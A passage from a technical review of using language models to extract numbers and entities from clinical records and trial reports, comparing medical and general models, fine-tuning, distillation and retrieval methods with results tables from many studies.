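| Apertus 70B | 64.7% | MeditronFO | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 49.5% | MediPhi | 37.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | MedGemma | 72.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 68.6% | MeditronFO | 68.2% |

The loss ranges from almost nothing to 27 points, and it is partly avoidable. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues added a sample of general instructions to the medical data, the medical version of Apertus 70B reached 61.9%, close to the original model's 64.7%. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026), merging a clinical model with the general Llama 3.1 8B Instruct preserved both clinical skill and the ability to follow instructions.

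These experiments show that medical training can make models worse at arithmetic and at following format rules. They don't prove that forgetting caused the gaps in ClinicNumRobBench, because that test compared finished models whose developers used different data and settings. They also don't show that medical training makes a model worse at copying a stated count. For extraction, getting worse at following instructions may matter more than getting worse at arithmetic, since a correct number in an unusable form is still a failed extraction.

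### The case for medical training

The argument for medical training is that interpreting medical text requires medical knowledge. A model that can recognize "EF" as ejection fraction, or two names as the same drug, should be better at matching a number to the right label. Comparing a medical model with the base model it was trained from shows whether this benefit outweighs any loss of earlier abilities during the extra training.

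Early comparisons found little benefit from medical training, even on medical questions. Jeong (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with the base models they were built from. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 26.7% of cases, tied in 16.7% and significantly worse in 56.7%. According to an earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), the models in each pair differed only in their medical pretraining. The researchers also optimised the prompts for both models, so that the result would not depend on a prompt that suited only one. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, reached a similar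 conclusion for medical data that the models had not seen.

Later results are more favourable, at least for medical knowledge. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues averaged scores on five medical tests and found that medical training raised Apertus 8B by 13 points and Apertus 70B by 7 points. Stronger base models gained less. Gemma 3 27B improved by 1.3 points with the same training data and by 2.7 points in Google's own medical version, MedGemma. The medical versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3.5-mini each scored about 0.6 points lower than the originals, a difference too small to be meaningful.

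In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, physicians also rated fewer free-text answers as inaccurate from MedGemma 4B (15.4%) than from Gemma 3 4B (18.5%). Results for checking medical answers against guidelines were mixed in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. MedGemma 27B had a sensitivity of 83%, compared with 46% for Gemma 3 27B, but OpenBioLLM 70B had a sensitivity of only 33%, compared with 61% for Llama 3 70B.

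### Comparisons on extracted numbers

Few studies compare medical models with their base models on extracting numbers, and none of the recent ones uses trial results. PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral scored poorly on trial reports, but these scores are weak evidence about the effect of medical training because both models have short input limits. The available evidence comes from prescriptions, laboratory reports and clinical notes.

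In *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*, Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025) extracted dates, durations, quantities and refills from about 10,000 prescriptions for opioid addiction. They measured coverage, the share of prescriptions for which a model produced a valid record that they could match by clinic, patient, date and drug. They also measured the share of matched records that were entirely correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of all prescriptions that a model got right.

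| Model | Coverage | Matched records fully correct | All prescriptions fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 93.1% | 92.2% | 85.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.0% | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 34.3% | 68.1% | 23.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.5% | 78.0% | 51.1% |

MedGemma 27B, the larger medical model, scored 16 points higher than its base model, but the smaller medical model scored 28 points lower than its base. Nearly all of MedGemma 27B's gain came from producing more usable records, since it and its base were about equally accurate on the quantities in the records they matched. Qwen2.5 32B, a general model, did slightly better than MedGemma 27B, with about 87% of all prescriptions correct.

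The result for the larger model was the opposite on laboratory reports. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) tested how well models extract test names, results, units and other details from images of report pages. The table shows F1 scores on four collections.

| Reports | MedGemma 1 27B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 1 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 2 | 76 | 93 | 78 | 84 |
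| Dataset 3 | 66 | 74 | 50 | 61 |
| Dataset 4 (synthetic) | 5 | 52 | 25 | 41 |
| Mendeley (14 images) | 69 | 89 | 85 | 83 |

The general model did better in seven of the eight comparisons. MedGemma 27B's F1 of 5 is so low that the model may have failed to produce the required format, though the report doesn't explain the score. MedGemma 1.5 4B reached 91, 71 and 64 on the first three collections, but its training included laboratory reports, so those scores result from training on the task itself.

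Other comparisons used a general model that was not the medical model's base, so they can't isolate the effect of medical training. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography* (Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracting pressure measurements from 1,342 Portuguese heart reports. MedGemma 4B had an F1 of 0.880 for detecting which measurements were present, and Llama 3 8B had 0.878. Both gave the exact value for about 94% of the measurements they found. MedLlama, another medical model, produced no output in the required format. Even when it was forced to follow the format, its F1 was at most 0.286, so formatting was not its only problem.

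In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, MedGemma extracted 69.3% of variables correctly from patients' charts, compared with 59.4% for Llama 3.3. Many of these variables, such as smoking history and disease location, are not numbers. Medical knowledge may well help with such variables, even if it does little to help with counts stated explicitly in the text.

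## How much does training on labelled examples help, and how many are needed?

Fine-tuning on labelled examples of the extraction task usually raises scores a great deal for finding names and relations. In a 2026 Japanese clinical study, the open model that scored best without fine-tuning improved from an F1 of 0.337 to 0.908 after it was fine-tuned. For a single well-defined field, 50 to 100 examples can be enough, while tasks with many categories may take thousands of labelled entities. Very little of this evidence concerns extracting exact numbers, for which the benefit is probably smaller.

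### How fine-tuning works

The older method uses an encoder, a small model that reads a whole passage and assigns a label to every word. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and whose standard version has about 110 million parameters. Biomedical versions such as BioBERT and PubMedBERT had pretraining on journal articles. To fine-tune an encoder, annotators first mark the entities in a set of texts. A program then turns their marks into one tag per word: B for the beginning of an entity, I for the inside and O for everything else. An invented sentence would look like this:

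| Word | Acute | liver | failure | occurred | in | 6 | of | 120 | patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | B-disease | I-disease | I-disease | O | O | B-count | O | B-group size | O |

For each word, the encoder outputs a probability for every possible tag. The training program calculates a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct tag. The loss is 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 if *p* is 0.1. The program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this over the whole dataset, usually several times. Many systems add a final layer that scores the sequence of tags as a whole, so that an I tag doesn't follow an O tag.

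An encoder of this kind can only label words in the text, so it can't invent or calculate a value. It can label 6 as a count and 120 as a group size, but the tags don't record which arm the numbers belong to, so another model or a set of rules has to connect them.

A generative model learns to write the answer instead. Each training example pairs a prompt, containing the instructions and the text, with the correct output, such as a list of entities in JSON. The loss adds up over the tokens of that output:

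$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the correct output.

Changing every weight in a model with tens of billions of parameters takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by freezing the original weights and training two small matrices, *A* and *B*, for each large weight matrix *W*:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

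If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank *r* of 16, *A* and *B* together contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. The constant α sets how strongly *A* and *B* affect the result. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing each frozen weight in four bits.

Generative models take more computing power to train than encoders. In *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER* (Ye and Mitchell, 2026), fine-tuning the 24-billion-parameter generative model Mistral Small 3.1 took 22 hours on a high-end H100 graphics card. Fine-tuning the encoder BioLinkBERT on the same data took 50 minutes on a weaker card.

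### What the examples teach

Much of what a model learns from labelled examples is the annotators' conventions about where an entity starts and ends and what counts as one. *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (Zhao and Goto, 2025) examines cases in which GPT-4 gave a reasonable answer that broke a dataset's rules. One dataset requires separate entries for the name and the abbreviation in "Parkinson's disease (PD)", but GPT-4 sometimes gave only one. Another excludes the word "deficiency" on its own, but GPT-4 marked it as a disease.

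In a third example, a sentence stated that the drug mexiletine controlled a patient's abnormal heart rhythm. GPT-4 labelled this a positive correlation, presumably because the drug helped. Under the guidelines it is a negative correlation, because the drug reduces the disease, and nobody could work out that rule from medical knowledge alone.

Labelled examples can teach a model conventions that aren't written down anywhere. One set of abstracts had an average of 2.16 chemical–disease relations each. A fine-tuned BERT model predicted an average of 2.27 and GPT-4 predicted 2.88, although GPT-4 was more accurate overall. The BERT model had learned from its training data how many relations the annotators usually marked.

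Entity boundaries remain difficult for models even after training on thousands of examples. Lv, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets: GENIA, which marks proteins, DNA and cell types in English, and CMeEE-V2, which marks medical entities in Chinese. Each has at least 15,000 training texts. All four models scored low without fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model, GLM4-9B, reached an F1 of 79.6% on GENIA and 76.2% on CMeEE-V2. In 65.2% of its remaining errors on the Chinese data, it marked text that overlapped a real entity but had the wrong boundaries. About half of these boundary errors were off by no more than two tokens.

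The output format also mattered. GLM4-9B scored highest when it copied the text and put square brackets around each entity. When it had to give each entity's start and end positions as numbers in JSON, its F1 was 2 to 3 points lower, probably because language models are poor at counting characters.

### Scores before and after training

*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent comparison. The researchers trained two BERT models and nine open generative models on the same 1,672 sentences and tested them on 433 others. The sentences came from published case reports of rare diseases, in which annotators had marked 113 categories of entity. The categories distinguish, for example, whether a finding is present or absent and whether it concerns the patient or someone else.

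The table shows F1 for the BERT models and six of the generative ones. Unlike exact matching, relaxed matching accepts an entity if it contains the reference text or is contained in it, as long as the category is right.

| Model | Zero-shot, relaxed | Fine-tuned, relaxed | Fine-tuned, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.273 | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.337 | 0.908 | 0.871 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.319 | 0.907 | 0.871 |
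| Qwen3 30B | 0.235 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 13B | 0.038 | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 1.8B | 0.017 | 0.833 | 0.780 |
| NICT-BERT (general) | – | 0.841 | 0.803 |
| UTH-BERT (clinical) | – | 0.836 | 0.764 |

Without training on labelled examples, every generative model scored far below the BERT models. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached only 0.265. After training, all eight generative models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models. Training also nearly removed the differences between medical models and their general counterparts, leaving gaps of at most 0.007 in relaxed F1.

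These gains depended on the maximum answer length. The test sentences averaged about 30 different entities, so the answers were long. When Han and colleagues limited answers to 900 tokens, all nine fine-tuned models scored below the BERT models. About a fifth of the sentences hit the limit, but they contained about half of all the entities. The larger models' recall was 0.57 to 0.59 on those sentences and 0.91 to 0.94 on the rest. A limit like this could also cut off a long table of side effects and make a good model appear to have missed the last rows.

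Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same order with older models in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, an earlier comparison that tested GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 on journal text. The column for GPT-4 with examples shows the better of its results with one and five worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, with examples | LLaMA 2 13B, zero-shot | LLaMA 2 13B, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned BERT |
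|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.394 | 0.915 | 0.950 |
| Disease names | 0.583 | 0.639 | 0.221 | 0.868 | 0.909 |
| Chemical–protein relations | 0.325 | 0.376 | 0.139 | 0.461 | 0.734 |
| Drug interactions | 0.297 | 0.331 | 0.131 | 0.622 | 0.792 |

Adding a few examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's scores by 3 to 6 points. Fine-tuning raised LLaMA 2's scores by 32 to 65 points, but LLaMA 2 started much lower and still scored below BERT on every task.

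Zero-shot models came closer to fine-tuned ones on simple relations. Brokman, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs*, tested GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on seven datasets. For drugs given in combination, o1 had an F1 of 0.721, compared with 0.771 for an earlier fine-tuned model. For chemicals and proteins, which have several types of relation, o1 scored 0.265 and a fine-tuned model 0.690. On BioRED, a dataset with eight types of relation and sometimes more than 90 relations in one abstract, o1 reached 0.232 and GPT-4 only about 0.1. The earlier studies calculated F1 in slightly different ways, so only the largest differences are informative.

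Fine-tuning does not always give the best results. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026), o1 with one worked example had the highest F1 on single sentences (0.89), just ahead of a fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Pro. Fine-tuning the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash gave worse results than putting examples in the prompt. Ye and Mitchell's fine-tuned Mistral model scored below the best BERT model on four of five datasets, with gaps ranging from slight to clear.

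Training can even make exact extraction worse. Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *PubMedCausal*, trained four small models with LoRA on about 2,000 passages to extract causes and effects from abstracts. Exact-match F1 fell in all four, for example from 0.153 to 0.102 for Mistral 7B. Scores based on similarity of meaning rose in two models and fell in two. The researchers used the same training settings for every model, so better settings might have reversed the result, and they ran each test only once. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model with default settings could easily get the same outcome.

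### Convention or misunderstanding?

Writing the annotators' rules into the prompt can help a zero-shot model that fails only because it doesn't know them, but not one that misreads the text. Zhao and Goto's experiments with GPT-4o give a rough idea of how much each problem contributes. They started with a simple prompt like those in earlier studies, then let the model reason in ordinary prose before it filled in the required format, and finally added the annotation guidelines.

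| Task | Simple prompt | Reasoning first | Reasoning and guidelines | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names (BC5CDR) | 0.775 | 0.850 | 0.902 | 0.940 |
| Disease names (BC5CDR) | 0.519 | 0.684 | 0.760 | 0.866 |
| Disease names (NCBI) | 0.676 | 0.757 | 0.810 | 0.897 |
| Relations (BioRED) | 0.274 | 0.406 | 0.567 | 0.589 |

The guidelines closed 22% to 32% of the original gap between GPT-4o and BERT for the three sets of names, and 51% for relations. Having the model reason before answering closed a further 37% to 48% of the original gap on all four tasks, which suggests that a large part of the gap came from making the model answer in a fixed format without working through the text. This left 23% to 39% of the gap for names and 7% for relations.

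Written conventions account for perhaps a quarter of the gap for names and half for relations. These estimates are rough, partly because the guideline version also made the model check its first answers, which may have produced some of the gain. The remaining gap could come from misreading, or from unwritten habits of the annotators that BERT had learned from thousands of examples.

In the Japanese study, disagreement about entity boundaries explains little of the shortfall against the BERT models. MedGemma's zero-shot F1 was 0.218 with exact matching and 0.337 with relaxed matching, which forgives most boundary errors but still left it about 0.5 below the BERT models. Output format problems also explain little, since forcing valid JSON with permitted categories changed F1 by at most 0.014 in seven of the nine models. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from wrong categories, missed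 entities and entities marked unnecessarily. With 113 categories, many of the category errors are probably matters of convention.

Ye and Mitchell's error counts support this. Their hardest dataset, MedMentions, has 21 entity types. About 44% of GPT-4o's errors on it were in the right place but had the wrong type or boundaries, or merged several entities into one. Another 35% were phrases that the annotators had not marked, and 20% were omissions. Extracting an unmarked phrase can be a real mistake, but the phrase can also be a medical term that the annotators chose to leave out.

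Some of the apparent errors were correct answers. Brokman and colleagues found that relations counted against the models were frequently correct ones that the annotators had missed. They also give an example where the model extracted "methamphetamine-induced psychosis" as the disease that methamphetamine caused, while the reference had only "psychosis". On BioRED, however, the models made obvious mistakes and sometimes claimed the opposite of the real relationship, which would be wrong under any annotation guideline.

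### How many examples are enough?

The number of labelled examples needed depends on the task, so learning curves, which show accuracy at several training-set sizes, are more useful than a single recommendation. One of the clearest comes from *ArcTEX*, a system that extracts cancer data from clinical text. The researchers took models they had already fine-tuned on other items and trained them on examples of new items. The table shows average accuracy on the new items.

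| Examples per item | RoBERTa (general encoder) | BioBERT (medical encoder) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 84.1% | 86.0% | 75.2% |
| 20 | 89.8% | 89.8% | 75.1% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 94.2% | 76.2% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 95.0% | 77.4% |

The encoders made most of their progress with the first 20 examples and almost none after 50. Llama hardly improved, which shows that 100 examples don't guarantee a gain. Its result doesn't apply to all generative models, because those in the Japanese study improved enormously, and a different training recipe might well have helped Llama.

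Harder tasks need more labelled examples. On MedMentions, Ye and Mitchell compared a fine-tuned encoder with a Mistral model that was not fine-tuned but received the ten most similar annotated abstracts in its prompt.

| Annotated abstracts available | PubMedBERT, fine-tuned | Mistral Small 3.1, ten examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.370 | 0.433 |
| 40 | 0.411 | 0.449 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.454 |
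| 2,635 | 0.639 | 0.509 |

The first three rows come from a test on 40 abstracts and the last from the full test set, so small differences between them mean little. Ye and Mitchell estimate that training begins to beat prompting at about 60 abstracts. Mistral Small dates from March 2025, and a stronger model would presumably do better with ten examples, so training would need more abstracts to beat it or would not beat it at all.

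With clinical notes, a few hundred labelled examples have been enough to match a good commercial model. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) used 622 notes from Japanese clinics, 500 for training and 122 for monitoring the training. The fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B had an average F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.875 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 18 examples in its prompt. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters reached 0.822 after training.

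Gemma 27B and Claude differed by 0.030 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.140) on a test set of only 151 notes, so the study doesn't show which is better. Anyone with a few hundred labelled notes has to decide how many to use for training and how many to keep for testing whether the training helped.

Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, tested how much a larger training set helps. Their notes come from a medical licensing exam in which students examined actors who played patients. For each case, the model received a list of features, such as a particular symptom, and had to find the matching words in the student's note or leave the answer empty. Fine-tuned on 700 notes, Mistral Nemo had an F1 of 0.983 under the more lenient matching rule and 0.968 under the stricter one. With 100 notes, it had 0.973 under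 the lenient rule, and the paper gives both 0.960 and 0.952 for the stricter one. Training on seven times as many notes raised F1 by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

Abumelha and colleagues also counted invented and missed features in 1,839 test notes. With examples in the prompt but no training, the model invented 3,081 features and missed 6,376, or about 31% of all those present. After training, the same model invented 311 and missed 708, or about 3.5%. The training had a second stage that penalised confident wrong answers, so ordinary fine-tuning alone might have achieved less.

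These results are about as favourable as one could expect, because all the notes describe the same ten cases, so the same features appear in the training and test sets. Counts of "examples" from different studies are hard to compare because one example can contain many labels. At the average of 14 features per note, a hundred notes would contain about 1,400 labels. The 1,672 training sentences in the Japanese study probably contain nearly 60,000 marked entities, if they are as dense as the test sentences.

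There appear to be no published learning curves for lymph node counts in pathology reports or for complete 2×2 tables from trial reports. The nearest evidence is from single fields, where encoders achieved most of their improvement with 50 to 100 examples per field. A trial record would probably need more examples because its fields depend on each other and its layout varies more.

Label quality also matters. When Ye and Mitchell trained an encoder on labels with a noise level of 50% (an F1 of about 0.5), its score fell by 20% to 30%. Generative models given equally noisy labels as prompt examples typically lost about 10% at most. Training on 100 careful labels may therefore work better than training on 500 careless ones, though no study here tested this directly.

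### Labels from a larger model

Expert labels are expensive, so some researchers use a large model to label examples and then train a small model on those labels, a method called distillation. The small model is cheap to run on millions of documents, and a hospital can keep it on its own computers.

Zhao and Goto collected 2,361 recent articles and had GPT-4o mark the chemicals, the diseases and the relations between them. A BERT model trained on these labels reached an F1 of 0.646, almost the same as one trained on experts' labels (0.650). On a second task, sorting abstracts by cancer topic, a BERT model trained on about 1,100 human-labelled texts reached 0.873. One trained on 3,000 articles labelled by GPT-4o reached 0.817, so the extra examples did not make up for the difference in quality.

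GPT-4o scored 0.781 on the relations and 0.841 on the topics, so the student did worse than its teacher on both. On MedMentions, however, BioLinkBERT did slightly better than its teacher, Mistral, with an F1 of 0.521 against 0.509. It was trained on Mistral's labels at a noise level of 50%, which is close to the noise level of the labels as Mistral produced them.

A small model trained on a large model's labels also learns the large model's errors. Phi-4's errors were mostly omissions, and BioLinkBERT's recall fell from 0.646 to 0.404 after training on Phi-4's labels at the same noise level. With labels from Mistral, whose errors were more evenly mixed, recall fell only to 0.549. This could be a serious problem for extracting numbers. If the large model sometimes copies percentages as counts, as GPT-4 and Mistral did in the trial reports that Yun and colleagues tested, the small model would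 learn to do the same, and comparing its output with the large model's would not reveal the error.

### Models trained on clinical trials

*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* introduced LEADS in 2025, the largest attempt to train a model on trial literature. Its developers fine-tuned a general model on 633,759 instructions built from 21,335 systematic reviews and the publications and trial registry entries linked to them. The tasks include writing search queries, selecting studies, and extracting participant statistics and trial results, so LEADS is one of the few models trained to extract the numbers a meta-analysis needs.

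LEADS did better than GPT-4o and other general models on all the tasks. On a separate set of newer reviews, though, it did only about as well as GPT-4o and Deep Research, an agent that searches the web. This suggests that part of its lead came from test material that resembled its training data. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and the general models of late 2025 are much better at extracting trial results. In a test described in the preprint of the LEADS paper, clinicians and researchers extracted data with an accuracy of 0.85 with LEADS and 0.80 without it, and using LEADS saved them 27% of their time.

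*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review, cites work in which models fine-tuned only on randomised trials were given other kinds of study and invented the details that a trial would have had, because every training example had contained such details. Including documents where the correct answer is blank would presumably prevent this. The exam notes in the study by Abumelha and colleagues had such blanks, and their model invented far less after training.

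Training on labelled examples works well for extracting gene–disease relations, even with a moderately old model. In *BioTriplex*, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 reached an F1 of 0.76 on BioRED's gene–disease relations, compared with 0.71 for the best earlier system. These relations contain no quantities.

### From names to numbers

Hardly any of these studies score exact numbers. Kunle-John and colleagues removed every passage that contained a number, to make annotation easier. Chen, Brokman, and Zhao and Goto used datasets of chemical, gene and disease names and the relations between them.

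Yoshihara and colleagues are an exception, because they required an exact match for body temperature and for the date symptoms began. The model may have to calculate that date from the date of the visit, for example when a note says "yesterday morning". But the headline F1 is an average over nine groups of items, most of them yes/no questions about symptoms, and temperature is grouped with four of those questions. A model could therefore have a high average and still copy the wrong temperature fairly often.

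The same study shows that extracting numbers also depends on conventions. Three physicians independently recorded the temperature in 216 notes, and all three gave the same value in only 71.8% of them. The rule was to record the highest temperature in the note, which is easy to overlook when a note gives several. A model could learn this rule from training examples or from one sentence in a prompt.

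The Japanese case reports also mark numeric values, though only as text with a category. After fine-tuning, Med42, a medical version of Llama, found 94% of the values that belonged to the patient, but only 22% of those that belonged to something else. The 22% is uncertain because the test included only 63 values of that kind. In one sentence, the model labelled a 3 from a formula for converting a blood sugar measure as the patient's result. The 94% is encouraging, but it doesn't measure whether the model could attach each value to the right test and date.

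Relaxed matching is also unsuitable for numbers. It gives credit when one string contains the other, which makes sense if the model writes "dermis" and the reference has "superficial dermis". But it would also match 12 with 120, so only exact-match scores can support conclusions about counts.

Fine-tuning would probably teach a model to keep to an output format, to leave fields blank when the text gives no value, and to follow a fixed rule when the text gives several possible values, such as using the number of patients analysed as the denominator. These skills resemble what the models learned from names. MedGemma 1.5's gains on laboratory reports, which were part of its training, fit this expectation, although other things had also changed since the previous version.

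The benefit that comes from learning boundaries should mostly disappear for numbers, because it is clear where a number such as 120 begins and ends. There is also less room for improvement. The zero-shot models in the Japanese study had an F1 of at most 0.337, whereas the general models that Kravchuk and colleagues tested already got 91% to 97% of complete 2×2 tables right with a precise prompt, so fine-tuning could add at most 3 to 9 percentage points.

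It is doubtful whether labelled examples improve calculation. In the study of pancreatic cysts, a fine-tuned Llama model made calculation errors about four times as often as the GPT model. A training example shows the correct standard deviation or event count but usually not the steps, so the model has to infer the method from the result. This problem could be avoided by including the steps in the examples, or by having the model copy only the raw numbers and using ordinary software for the arithmetic.

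## Can retrieval, prompts and output rules replace training?

Retrieval, prompts and output rules can often replace training when a document states the numbers outright. The late 2025 models that got more than 90% of 2×2 tables right had a precise prompt and no extra training on the task. Trained models still tend to do better at finding the names of diseases and drugs. No published study appears to compare fine-tuning against prompts and output rules on complete trial results, so the evidence comes from separate studies of each method.

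### Finding the right passage in a long record

Retrieval can add passages from the document, general medical knowledge, or labelled examples that resemble the document to the prompt. Normally, only the document contains the number the user wants.

A retrieval program usually cuts the document into chunks and uses an embedding model to convert each chunk and the question into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. It then ranks the chunks by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the question's vector. This similarity is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The program adds the top few chunks to the prompt.

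In *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) compared this method with a search for medical terms. Their system, CLEAR, identifies the medical terms in the notes, selects those relevant to the question, adds synonyms and retrieves about 150 words on either side of each match. They tested six models on 18 facts from about 20,000 clinical notes.

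| | CLEAR | Embedding search | Whole note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| F1, GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| F1, Flan-T5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Input tokens per note | 1,100 | 3,800 | 6,100 |
| Seconds per note | 5.0 | 17.4 | 20.1 |

GPT-4 did slightly worse with embedding search than with the whole note, so poor retrieval can be worse than none. The text from embedding search overlapped with CLEAR's text by 77% on average whether the answer was right or wrong, so missing text doesn't seem to be the main reason. But in the failures, the most relevant chunk tended to rank lower. The program also queried the model separately for each chunk, about five times per note compared with 1.7 for CLEAR, and each query on irrelevant text gives the model another chance to extract something that isn't there.

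All 18 facts were yes/no, such as whether a patient was homeless or an X-ray showed pneumonia. Numbers are probably harder, because a search for "weight" might return ten weights from ten visits, and the model would still have to choose one.

*Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval for extracting information, including some numbers, from complete patient records. Their system, ACIE, runs at the university hospital in Essen, Germany, where the typical patient has 52 documents and the top 1% have at least 937. ACIE filled in 74 fields for each of 99 lymphoma patients.

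The researchers first tried ordinary retrieval with filters for date, hospital visit and document category. This failed because the document labels were unreliable. The recorded date matched the date in the document's text for at most 58.8% of documents. ACIE instead uses a general model, Qwen 3.6 35B, as an agent that searches the record, previews documents through short extracts, opens the promising ones and repeats this until it has found enough evidence. It has to cite the source passages for every value.

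ACIE also corrects for a weakness of embedding search, which tends to rank very short fragments too high. It multiplies the similarity of each chunk by a penalty that depends on the chunk's length ℓ in characters:

$$p(\ell) = \frac{2}{3}\min\left(\frac{\ell}{40}, 1\right) + \frac{1}{3}$$

The penalty multiplies the similarity of a 10-character fragment such as "Ki-67 high" by 0.5, so a similarity of 0.8 becomes a score of 0.4. A full sentence with a similarity of 0.6 keeps its score, so it now ranks higher.

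Two nuclear medicine physicians shared the work of comparing each answer with the record and accepting or rejecting it. The table separates the values ACIE returned from the fields it left empty.

| Field type | Values returned | Accepted | Left empty | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 213 | 98.1% | 678 | 98.4% |
| Category | 2,892 | 98.3% | 1,563 | 99.1% |
| Date | 392 | 91.8% | 202 | 69.8% |
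| Table | 205 | 71.2% | 92 | 98.9% |
| All types | 4,440 | 96.4% | 2,886 | 96.8% |

The result for numbers is very good, but most of the number fields were rightly empty, so a program that left them all blank would have been right about 75% of the time. It is more informative that the physicians rejected only 4 of the 213 numbers that ACIE returned. Tables were much harder because the model had to assemble events from several years into a timeline, and it dropped rows or guessed dates. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues did not test a simpler system on the same patients, so it is unclear how much the agent improved the results.

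For journal articles, the evidence on retrieval is thinner. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gives the model only the relevant sections of each article, with precision and recall above 0.8. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites a result in which GPT-4 was 68.8% accurate when software converted the PDFs automatically and 100% accurate when people selected the text by hand. That comparison does not separate the benefit of choosing the right passage from the benefit of avoiding conversion errors.

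Most trial reports now fit in a single prompt, so retrieval is less useful for them than for patient records. Retrieval can also separate numbers that belong together. A chunk might state that 30 patients in the placebo group died, while the group size of 105 appears only in a diagram three pages earlier. If a program finds each of two necessary passages 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it finds both about 90% of the time.

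### Outside knowledge and similar examples

Nagar, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known negative result on retrieval in *LLMs are not Zero-Shot Reasoners for Biomedical Information Extraction*. They tested three open models on sorting medical texts into categories and on finding entities. They compared a plain prompt with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also tried taking a majority vote over several such answers and adding PubMed abstracts or Wikipedia articles to the prompt. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for the sorting task.

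| Method | BioMistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 36.5 | 34.9 | 40.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 31.3 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| Chain-of-thought with PubMed | 14.7 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| Majority vote | 20.5 | 24.6 | 28.0 |
| Majority vote with PubMed | 19.2 | 25.5 | 27.2 |

The plain prompt worked best for every model. Nagar and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought and retrieval, which work well for answering medical questions, don't carry over easily to tasks that need precise structured output. They suggest that irrelevant retrieved text misled the models.

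Retrieval lowers scores less consistently than the conclusion implies. Adding PubMed text more than halved the scores when the model answered once, but changed them by at most 1.3 points when the final answer was chosen by a vote over several answers. The researchers never tested retrieval without chain-of-thought, so its effect on a plain prompt is unknown. Llama 2 70B was slightly better at finding entities with chain-of-thought and Wikipedia (10.6%) than with the plain prompt (8.6%), although both scores are too low to be useful.

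These models are also old and weak, and on average they sorted texts into categories no better than random guessing. Zhao and Goto found that reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-4o, which came much closer to a trained model's performance when it reasoned before filling in the required format. The chain-of-thought result therefore probably doesn't apply to current models.

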